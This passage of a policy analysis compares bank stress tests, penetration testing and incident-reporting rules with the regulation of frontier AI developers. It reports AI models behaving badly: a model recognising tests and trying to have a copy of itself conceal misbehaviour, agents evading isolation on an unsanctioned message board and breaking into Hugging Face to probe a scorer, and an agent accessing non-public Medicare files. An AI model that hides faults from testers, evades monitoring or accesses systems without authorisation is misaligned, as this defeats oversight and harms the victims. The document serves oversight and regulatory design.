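The order states that it creates no licence or approval requirement. It sets no consequence for a bad result, and its benchmark covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days. Thirty days is enough for hundreds of automated runs if the tests already exist, but not for a months-long trial with novices.

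*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed that the administration had completed the voluntary framework by the beginning of August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, and that the largest developers had not seen its details before officials briefed them on 4 August.

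As of 10 September, the White House had not published its framework for testing AI models. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive".

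Market pressure could make the tests less voluntary in practice. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies may come to treat a federal test as a seal of inspection. Banks should be wary of relying on one, because having been tested doesn't show that a model is safe. The government could find a model extremely good at hacking and still let the developer release it.

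### What a bank stress test does

In a supervisory stress test, the regulator invents a crisis and calculates how the crisis would affect each bank. In its 2025 test, the Federal Reserve assumed that US unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. It ran this scenario through its own models, using detailed data from 22 large banks, and published each bank's results.

The main result is a capital ratio, the bank's highest-quality capital divided by its assets after weighting them for risk. Suppose a bank has $60 billion of this capital and $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. In the scenario, it loses $25 billion more than it earns. Its capital falls to $35 billion and, if its assets don't change, its ratio falls to 7%, which is above the 4.5% minimum. The size of the fall also helps determine how much extra capital the bank must hold in normal times.

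AI regulators could copy the common scenario used in bank stress tests. If one authority ran the same simulated attacks on every frontier model, with the same token budget and scoring rule, the results would be comparable and no developer could choose an easy test. AISI already does something close to this with the models it receives.

### Why AI has no capital ratio

A pass mark is harder to set for an AI model than for a bank stress test. Capital absorbs losses from any source, so supervisors can add up a bank's losses on mortgages, corporate loans and trading and compare the total with its capital. An AI developer has no equivalent reserve to absorb the harm from both a cyberattack and a biological attack, and a regulator can't usefully add a model's 30% success rate at hacking to its 60% score on a biology exam.

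It is also unclear how much harm a given score implies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. The benchmarks may exaggerate the danger, OpenAI's safeguards may have worked, or attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, and each explanation would justify a different pass mark.

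Any threshold a regulator chose would also quickly become outdated. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. By December, nearly every model may pass a test that separated safe models from dangerous ones in January.

Capital ratios can also be misleading. Lehman Brothers reported a ratio of about 11%, on a broader measure of capital, days before it went bankrupt in September 2008. But regulators can examine decades of bank failures to see where the ratio was unreliable. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

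For now, an AI pass mark has to be narrower than a bank's. A regulator could, for example, bar a developer from offering the public a model that completes a specified type of attack in more than 5% of runs with its safeguards on. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but so was the 4.5% minimum for banks when regulators first agreed on it.

### How banks check their own models

Banks also use models, for example to estimate how many borrowers will default. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on how to keep errors in such models from causing losses. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the withdrawn documents, which include separate guidance on credit scoring and on models for detecting money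 laundering.

The central idea in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* is "effective challenge". The people who check a model need the expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They usually check the model before the bank first uses it. If the bank needs the model urgently, it may use it before the check but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

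The checkers examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense. They also compare its predictions with what happens, and they keep monitoring it in case its performance gets worse. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 do. If borrowers default independently, that difference is far too large to be bad luck, so the bank has to adjust or rebuild the model.

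The new guidance leaves out AI agents and generative AI, which produces text, images or code, because the agencies considered both too novel and fast-changing. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the guidance is not enforceable, that it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI.

On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, which National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says creates no new requirements. One useful idea in it is to judge an AI system by what it has permission to do. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC notes that a simple agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Tolomia's *U.S.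 bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026) reports that examiners had already started asking about AI in every routine examination, including whether a bank has an emergency shutdown.

All of this concerns banks that use AI, not the companies that build it. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is too narrow for a model that could help someone attack a hospital. But its three conditions for effective challenge would also work well for AI developers. METR has the expertise to challenge OpenAI and doesn't work for it, but it depends on OpenAI for access and cannot make the company change a model or delay its release.

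### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a loan-default model, a frontier model may detect when it is being tested. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw the model reason about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

An AI model could learn in training to behave differently when it is being tested, even if no one intended it. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that did this in the company's diesel cars. It detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. European regulators responded by adding tests on ordinary roads.

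METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them. A regulator who sees a model's test results improve might therefore be unable to tell whether the model has become safer or just better at passing the tests.

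Testers can make tests look more like ordinary use and compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. They can also read the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI gave METR in raw form. Reading the reasoning works best if the developer doesn't train the model to make it look acceptable, because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training, but says that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. Establishing that requires much deeper access to the developer's internal systems.

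### Secret and published tests

The Federal Reserve has long published its stress scenarios but kept many details of its models confidential so that banks couldn't arrange their assets to suit the calculation. Banks complained that they couldn't predict or challenge their results, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on both the models and the scenarios.

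A bank that prepares for a published recession scenario becomes better able to survive that kind of recession. A developer gains nothing comparable from seeing AI test tasks in advance. It could train the model to fail them so that it appears less capable, or the answers could end up in the training data by accident and inflate the score. Publishing some tasks would also give attackers useful instructions.

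These are good reasons for the US government to classify its hacking benchmark, but not to keep the whole framework secret. A regulator can publish the threats it tests for, the token budget, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the threshold, while keeping the tasks confidential and replacing them regularly. Developers could then challenge a bad method without seeing the tasks.

### Certifying the process

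Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and colleagues Tabassi and Duffy accept in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. They recommend that the proposed US standards body certify developers' testing processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's score on a single day. They also want the body to state plainly that confidence in its early evaluations is only provisional.

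Bank supervisors can ask who checked a bank's model, what those people found and what the bank did about it, without telling the bank what default rate to predict. An inspector could likewise ask Alder whether it fixed its scoring rule in advance, how many tokens it allowed, whether an outside team repeated the tests, and which changes trigger a new round of testing. These questions would still be useful after a benchmark became too easy.

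Banking also shows how approved methods can fail. Before the 2008 crisis, supervisors let large banks use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they needed for trading. The models estimated a daily loss that a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three times a year. In 2008 some banks exceeded it dozens of times, partly because the models relied on data from calmer years.

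The banks could at least count those days and see that their models were wrong. An AI developer has no daily record of catastrophes to check its predictions against, but it can use smaller events. If Alder's tests suggest that its filters stop 99% of hacking requests, and its staff then find that customers regularly get past the filters, the certified process has failed and Alder should have to explain why.

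A certificate for good testing also doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to release. Alder could test its model well and find that it successfully attacks defended networks half the time with every safeguard on. The regulator would still need a limit for deciding whether that result is a fail.

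## Testing the developer's defences with simulated attacks

A developer can adopt every control on a regulator's list and still lose its model weights because one employee keeps a password in a shared spreadsheet. Financial regulators look for gaps like this with threat-led penetration tests, in which hired experts attack a bank as criminals or spies would, without its security staff knowing. A threat-led test covers the whole firm, including whether employees fall for a fake email and whether anyone notices the intruder, whereas an ordinary penetration test often looks for technical flaws in a single system.

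Britain introduced its version, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. DORA has since made these tests compulsory for selected firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure, which mirrors TIBER-EU.

### The procedure for a bank

Suppose Dunmore, the invented British bank, owns a large bank in Ireland that the ECB supervises directly. Regulators have listed the Irish bank as systemically important, so it must normally undergo DORA's test every three years. The same applies to clearing houses, the largest exchanges and insurers, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can excuse a firm whose risks don't justify a test, or ask for tests more often.

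Once the authority notifies the Irish bank, the bank has three months to name the person who will lead the test and to give the test a code name. That person sets up a small control team. Within the bank, only the control team and the board should know about the test.

Within six months of the notification, the board must approve a document that lists the bank's critical functions and explains which of them the testers will attack. The Irish bank includes its payment service. For each system behind that service, the document sets "flags", the targets the testers try to reach, such as the ability to alter a payment record. The ECB checks the scope and later follows up on the findings, according to slides by McCaul (2024), then a member of its Supervisory Board.

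An outside intelligence company then spends about four weeks finding out what a real attacker could learn about the bank, including leaked passwords and what staff post online about their work. It also identifies likely attackers and proposes scenarios. The head of the control team picks at least three, one of which may involve a threat that doesn't exist yet.

The testers attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks and report every week to the control team and the authority's test managers. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. The testers can then try the later stages of an attack, which a real intruder with more time might reach without help. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it endangers data or payments.

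When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the defenders must write their own report and replay the attack step by step with the testers. They compare what the testers did with what the bank's logs recorded, then explore other attacks together.

After the authority confirms that both reports are complete, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the cause, the remedy, the expected completion date and the staff responsible.

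The authority then issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other countries can recognise the test. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and the Irish bank would receive one even if testers gained full control of its payment system.

An external testing team must have a manager with at least five years in this kind of testing and at least two other members with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The European Union requires banks under direct ECB supervision to hire external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must hire external testers for every third test. The intelligence company must always be external.

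CBEST follows much the same steps but has no fixed interval between tests. British regulators can ask for a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also request one. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* says a project takes 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for penetration testing.

### What the attackers found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. A tactic is a single step, such as stealing a password or moving to another computer, so the total is not a count of break-ins. The report gives no count of failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

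Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had failed to install software updates and had given accounts more access than they needed. Staff stored passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and some help desks barely checked who was calling. Some firms had not properly separated their development systems from their live ones, which is also a risk for AI companies, where researchers constantly run new code.

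The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) had already stressed basic precautions, and even then it was doing so "again". This repetition shows that well-funded companies under close supervision can leave simple gaps, though it doesn't prove that firms ignored their own results, because the group of firms changes from year to year. There is little reason to expect a fast-growing AI developer to do better.

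Self-assessment would probably have missed some of these gaps. In 2025 the same firms rated their own use of threat intelligence above target in every area. Those ratings cover only one part of security, but they are a reason not to rely on a developer's opinion of its own defences.

### The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test

In 2024 the ECB ran an exercise without attackers. It told 109 banks to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of their core systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire and submitted documents. A sample of 28 also had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and received visits from supervisors. The ECB (2024) concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve in some areas.

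The exercise seems to have increased banks' security spending. In *Cyber risk and bank supervision*, Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues used confidential ECB data to predict how much each bank should have invested in security in 2020 and 2021, given its risks and finances. They classed the roughly half of banks that fell furthest short of the prediction as laggards. After the ECB signalled the exercise in March 2023, average security investment rose by about 45%, and laggards raised theirs by about 81% relative to the other banks. The test had no direct effect on capital requirements, and the ECB published no results for individual banks.

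The 45% figure is weak evidence because it only compares spending before and after the announcement. DORA had become law a few months earlier, and banks had until January 2025 to comply, so many would have spent more anyway. The comparison with other banks is better evidence, but laggards may also have had the most work to do for DORA. Some may have been between large projects in 2020 and 2021.

Abidi and colleagues found that the increase was large among laggards that supervisors examined closely, and small and statistically insignificant among the rest. However, one of their measures of close examination is how many serious problems supervisors found, and banks with serious problems had more reason to spend. The study makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that scrutiny alone can raise spending on security. Three of its six authors work at the ECB.

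### A test for a frontier developer

Alder, the fictional large developer, would have at least four critical functions to test. The table lists a target for each that testers can reach without causing the harm they are testing for.

| Critical function | Target for the testers | Limit on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | Copy a decoy file, as large as the real model but full of random numbers, out of the company | Testers never open or move the real weights |
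| Release controls | Get a harmless dummy model approved for release without the required sign-offs | The control team blocks the last step |
| Agent test environments | Reach a server that stands in for an outside company | The server belongs to the testers |
| Misuse safeguards | Get answers to harmless questions that Alder has told its filters to treat as dangerous | No real dangerous requests |

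Alder should face at least three simulated attackers: a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee and one of its own models. The Bank of England's CBEST guide describes simulating insiders as particularly valuable, because a firm's defences may be weaker inside its network than at the edge. For the third scenario, human testers can play the model, starting inside a sandbox with only an agent's permissions and trying to get out. A simple script could then imitate the speed of 1,000 agents, to check whether Alder's staff can revoke their access within the two-minute limit suggested earlier.

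Whether a developer needs a test should depend on how dangerous its models are, as with the expensive security duties, so Birch would need one despite its low revenue. If Birch rents a secure data centre that other start-ups also use, the start-ups could share the cost of a test. DORA already allows such pooled tests, in which one set of testers attacks a common supplier on behalf of several financial firms. It also requires banks' contracts for critical functions to make suppliers cooperate with tests.

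None of the four AI laws in force or about to start provides for covert attacks on a developer's live systems, so legislators would have to create the power to order them. In the EU, the AI Office could order the tests and borrow test managers from central banks that have run TIBER-EU. Britain's AI Security Institute could work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which already contributes to the CBEST findings. The test managers should not supervise Alder during the test. The European Commission strongly encourages this separation in finance, so that firms treat the test as a chance to learn.

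The same reasoning suggests that Alder shouldn't be punished for a weakness that testers find, only for failing to fix it on time. Otherwise its executives would have a reason to steer the testers away from the weakest systems.

### What outsiders test now

Outsiders who test AI developers mostly test the models. Neither AISI nor METR has a mandate to break into a developer's network. OpenAI and Anthropic pay members of the public who report flaws in their software or ways around their safeguards. These schemes involve far more people than a team of three testers, so they are useful for finding faults in filters, but they don't show whether the company would notice a patient intruder.

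Developers can also hire penetration testers privately. The developer then decides what the testers may attack, whether to warn its staff and whether to fix what they find, and a regulator may never see the report. A mandatory test would let an authority see the scope and the repair plan, which matters most for systems that a developer would rather leave out of the test.

### What AI developers would need to do differently

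Few people know both how to break into a well-defended network and how a frontier developer stores and runs its models. No tester could show five earlier assignments of this kind, because mandatory tests of AI developers don't exist yet. The EU's financial rules let a bank hire testers who fall short of the requirements in exceptional cases, if it reduces and records the resulting risks. An AI authority could allow a similar exception at first, pairing experienced bank testers with AI engineers. Those engineers shouldn't come from Alder's rivals, which would get a close look at its research.

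The shortage may be less serious than it sounds, because there are so few frontier developers. If each team ran two tests a year, five teams could test ten developers. It is harder to rotate testers. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between tests so that they face different methods, but five teams wouldn't give developers much choice.

Simulated attacks could also disrupt live systems. Financial testers must not deliberately interrupt critical services or go outside the agreed scope, and they must remove their tools and delete stolen passwords afterwards. CREST, the body that accredits CBEST testers, says accreditation also reduces the risk to live systems. The same rules would work for AI developers, but accidents there could be expensive. At the price used earlier, Alder's main training run cost about $700 million. If it lasted 100 days, a crash that destroyed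 six hours of work would cost about $1.75 million. Testers could avoid most of this risk by attacking shortly after the system saves its progress.

Using AI agents as attackers could cause a more serious accident. Real attackers use them, so a test without them may make Alder's defences look better than they are. But agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken into outside companies during tests, and an agent attacking a live network could do so again. For now, agents should attack only an isolated copy of Alder's systems, while people test the live ones. The copy will miss some faults, such as those on forgotten servers.

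The findings are dangerous too. A bank's test report would help someone rob that bank, and the EU rules let the authority ask for versions without sensitive details. A report on a way around Alder's filters could help any customer misuse the model immediately, and the same method might work on other companies' models. Alder should therefore keep the full report on an isolated system, and the authority should read it there instead of keeping a copy. If other developers might have the same weakness, the authority would still need to warn them, giving only enough detail for them to check.

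Publishing general findings would also be harder than in banking. When a year's results cover 13 firms, readers can't easily tell which firm's help desk was careless. If the authority tested only three developers, readers might guess correctly. The authority could combine several years of results or publish only the most common types of weakness.

Finally, the financial timetable is too slow for some AI risks. Even with the minimum 12-week attack, a bank that uses every deadline can take about 60 weeks from notification to repair plan. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow nearly eightfold in 60 weeks and about 200-fold in three years. Task length is only a rough guide to the threat, but a scenario written at the start of a test could be badly out of date by the end.

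Repeating the full test every few months would exhaust the testers and the developer's security staff. Buildings, staff vetting and the network around the weights change fairly slowly, so testing them once a year should be enough, with an extra test after a serious incident or a move to a new data centre. Filters and agent sandboxes can change every week, so Alder should have outsiders test them continuously, and the authority should be able to add a new attack method to these tests as soon as it learns of one.

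## Reporting incidents to the authorities

Simulated attacks won't reveal every weakness, so regulators also need to hear about real incidents. Financial firms detect and classify an incident, notify the supervisor, send updates and explain the cause. The supervisor can then warn other firms. The AI rules set similar deadlines, but the American ones leave out several of these steps and define an incident so narrowly that the theft of a model may not count.

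### How a bank reports an incident

Suppose Dunmore's Irish bank notices an intruder in its payment system at 10 a.m. on a Saturday. DORA requires a report only if the incident is "major". It must affect critical services to qualify, a condition that the EU's financial authorities made mandatory to simplify the test, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's *Final report on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2024). A successful malicious break-in meets this condition, and it is automatically major if it may lead to a loss of data. Any other incident that affects critical services must cross at least two of six thresholds:

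- it affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients (with similar limits for transactions and business partners);
- it lasts more than 24 hours, or takes a critical service down for more than two;
- it affects at least two EU countries;
- it costs more than €100,000;
- it harms the bank through lost, altered or exposed data;
- it damages the bank's reputation, for example through press coverage.

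A three-hour payment outage that cost €150,000 would therefore be major even without an attacker.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. The bank must send its first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. When a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller firms may wait until noon on the next working day, but banks get no such extension for their first two reports.

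The first notice is short and covers what happened, how the bank found out, which countries are affected and whether the bank has activated its continuity plan. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the notice, even if nothing has changed, and adds the attacker's methods and the systems affected. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report and must cover the root cause, how the bank resolved the incident and how much the incident cost.

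The 24-hour limit is weaker than it looks, because a bank that takes three days to decide that an incident is major still has four hours from that decision to report it. A supervisor can question the delay afterwards, but the bank hasn't automatically missed the deadline.

US banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident has materially disrupted their operations or is reasonably likely to. A phone call or email is enough. When regulators adopted this rule in 2021, they expected about 150 such incidents a year. The rule also requires a bank's technology suppliers to warn affected banks as soon as possible about serious disruption that lasts, or is likely to last, four hours or more.

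New York's financial cybersecurity regulation requires a firm to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The requirement covers incidents that are reasonably likely to materially harm the firm's normal operations, ransomware in a material part of its systems, and incidents that the firm must report to another authority. The firm must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours.

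### What AI developers have to report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
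- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The clause on weights leaves a serious gap because it applies only when death or injury results. Suppose a thief copies Alder's weights in March and uses them in September to attack a hospital, where a patient dies. Alder would have nothing to report under this clause until September, although the information would have been most useful to the authorities in March. Ziosi and others write that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Removing the words about death and injury from the clause would be a good start.

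Federal law may fill part of the gap. Once CISA's rule under the 2022 reporting act takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident. The theft of a model would probably count. But the act puts the duty on the victim, so it wouldn't require a developer to report that its own agents had attacked someone else.

A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice must report a serious incident if its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The code sets separate deadlines for different harms and explicitly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer must report a cybersecurity breach within five days but has ten days to report a death. One possible reason is that an attacker may still be active after a breach, while a model's part in a death may be harder to establish.

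The code doesn't specify when a breach is "serious". The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but the law firm Freshfields notes that it applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and doesn't cover the separate duty to report that falls on developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | What counts | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
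|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Major incident | Classification, or awareness for the outer limit | 4 hours from classification and normally within 24 hours of awareness; update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report a month after the latest update | Financial supervisor | Yearly anonymous totals |
| US banking agencies | Actual or likely material disruption | The bank's determination | 36 hours | Main federal regulator | Nothing routinely |
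| New York financial rules | Likely material harm, ransomware, or an incident reportable elsewhere | The firm's determination | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Nothing routinely |
| EU code for AI | Serious incident involving the model | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The code requires no publication of reports |
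| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Yearly anonymous totals from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California | Yearly anonymous totals from 2028 |
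| Illinois SB 315, engrossed text | Same as California | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; for imminent danger, as in California | Yearly anonymous totals by January 2029 |

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, explains that late amendments brought the New York act closer to California's but left some differences that affect compliance. The most obvious difference in incident reporting is the deadline, but the event that starts the reporting period matters as much. A developer that can wait for its own "determination" has a reason to keep investigating. New York also starts a 72-hour period when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief, but the act doesn't specify which of the two periods applies if they end on different days. The Illinois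 General Assembly's engrossed bill avoids this problem because only reasonable belief starts the period.

The start date of the Illinois duty is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine includes incident reporting among the duties that start on 1 January 2028, but the law takes effect a year earlier and the engrossed bill sets no later date for its reporting section. Developers would be safer preparing for the earlier date.

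The state laws require very little information. According to CounselStack's copy of SB 53's reporting section, the state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can choose to send an amended report if it learns more, but it never has to explain the cause. By contrast, the EU code requires developers to report the chain of events, their response and, in the final report, a root-cause analysis that includes the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed.

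### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

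The other incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the incident.

The table applies each rule to both incidents. The financial rules didn't bind anyone involved, so the table applies them as if the victim were a bank that learned of the Hugging Face attack on 16 July and of the Medicare access on 10 September. It applies the New York and Illinois laws as if they were already in force. A range of dates reflects uncertainty about when in August OpenAI found out.

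| Rule | Would Hugging Face count? | First report due | Would Medicare count? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Yes, if the access was "malicious" | 17 July | Yes, if the access was "malicious" | 11 September |
| US banking agencies | Only if it disrupted operations | 18 July | Probably not | 12 September if it did |
| New York financial rules | Probably | 19 July | Probably, if another authority had to be told | 13 September |
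| EU code for AI | Probably | 25 July | Unclear, depending on whether it was "serious" | 6 August to 5 September |
| California SB 53 | Arguable | 4 August | Probably not | 16 August to 15 September if it did |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois | Arguable | 23 July | Probably not | 4 August to 3 September if it did |

DORA's reporting criterion assumes a malicious human attacker. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. A bank in Hugging Face's position would still have reported the attack, because it would have seen an intruder and assumed malice. But OpenAI could have argued that an agent pursuing a test score isn't malicious. An AI rule should therefore depend on whether the access was unauthorised, regardless of intent.

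Only the deception clause in the state laws could apply to the Hugging Face attack, because nobody has reported deaths or injuries from it, or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it was testing hacking skills and not trying to elicit deception. The unsanctioned message board suggests that the agents were getting around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a test environment isn't the same as deceiving its staff. Both arguments are reasonable, which is a problem because a company may have to apply the rule within 72 hours.

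The EU code covers incidents throughout a model's life, but most duties under the AI Act apply once a model is on the EU market. If some of the agents ran on an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that it owed no report on them.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI told Australia between 10 and 40 days after it learned of the access, so it would have missed a 72-hour or five-day deadline whichever day in August it found out. It would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it found out on or after 26 August. But these rules require reports to authorities in Europe or the United States, so telling Australia wouldn't have satisfied any of them. None of the AI rules requires a developer to warn an organisation that its model has broken into.

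A duty to warn victims would be easy to add, since the US banking rule already makes suppliers warn the banks they serve. A developer could have 24 hours to tell a victim after concluding that its model had probably entered the victim's systems without permission. Some warnings might be false alarms, which would take up some of the victim's staff time. Without a warning, Medicare's administrators could check which files the agent had opened only if they had noticed the access themselves.

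OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn what its agent had done. No reporting deadline could have shortened that delay, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. Under DORA, firms report both when an incident occurred and when they detected it, whereas reports under the EU code include the incident's start and end dates but not the date of discovery. An AI regulator should ask for the dates of the first unauthorised action and of its discovery, and treat a long gap as evidence of poor monitoring. It should also expect developers to check their own logs when another company discloses an attack that their agents could have carried out. If OpenAI had done this as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it might have found the cause before 20 July.

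### What the authorities have published

DORA requires the EU's three financial authorities to publish an anonymized yearly report on the number, nature, effects and costs of major incidents. These totals show, for example, whether outages at suppliers are becoming more common, but a bank can't use them to decide which flaw to fix this week.

California must publish its first summary of AI incidents on 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the State of California's tracking page for the summary, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. Officials can share them with legislators and the governor, but may redact what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). The public therefore has no official count of how many reports, if any, the state has received in the law's first year.

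An annual summary of incidents is too slow for AI. After OpenAI's public disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found break-ins by its own models. If OpenAI had only reported confidentially to California, Anthropic might not have searched. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to other parts of government, but its reporting section has no provision for warning other developers.

Financial regulators warn firms more quickly. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) describes confidential advisories that regulators send to banks' chief risk officers and security officers, often with sensitive details removed. An AI authority could send similar advisories within a few days of an incident. In the Hugging Face case, a one-sentence advisory to check whether agents in hacking tests could reach the internet would have been enough.

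### Near misses

A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses matter more for AI than for banking because the worst AI outcomes are rare and irreversible, and regulators can't wait for one to happen to learn from it.

Neither DORA nor the AI rules require developers or banks to report most near misses. Under DORA, a firm may choose to report a serious cyber threat and say which thresholds an actual incident would have crossed. The EU code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident that the developer is already reporting. The American deception clause comes closest to requiring reports of near misses, since it can apply when nobody has been hurt. Large developers must send California and New York summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries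 could include near misses, but the laws don't require it.

Aviation has the best-known incident-reporting scheme. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, doesn't run the scheme. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

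Gupta and colleagues say NASA's aviation incident-reporting scheme contributed to a 95% fall in deaths on commercial flights over two decades. Aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also improved, so the figure can't show how much of the fall came from reporting. The separation between NASA, which collects the reports, and the aviation regulator is still worth copying. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, which has no power to punish developers, could collect reports of near misses, and other countries could use a similar body.

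Companies would have to report some near misses directly to the regulator. If an agent gets past every barrier except the last, that barrier may fail next time, and the regulator needs to know which company is at risk.

### Too many reports

A duty to report every near miss would overwhelm the authority. At the rate assumed earlier, Alder's 1,000 agents take 8.64 million significant actions a day. If only one action in a million is an attempt to do something forbidden that Alder's controls block, this single developer would have to report almost nine attempts a day, or more than 3,000 a year.

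American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports under anti-money-laundering rules in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank risks punishment for missing a suspicious customer but loses little by reporting a harmless one, so it reports when in doubt. Investigators can search the reports later, which makes some of them useful, but they can't read them all as they arrive.

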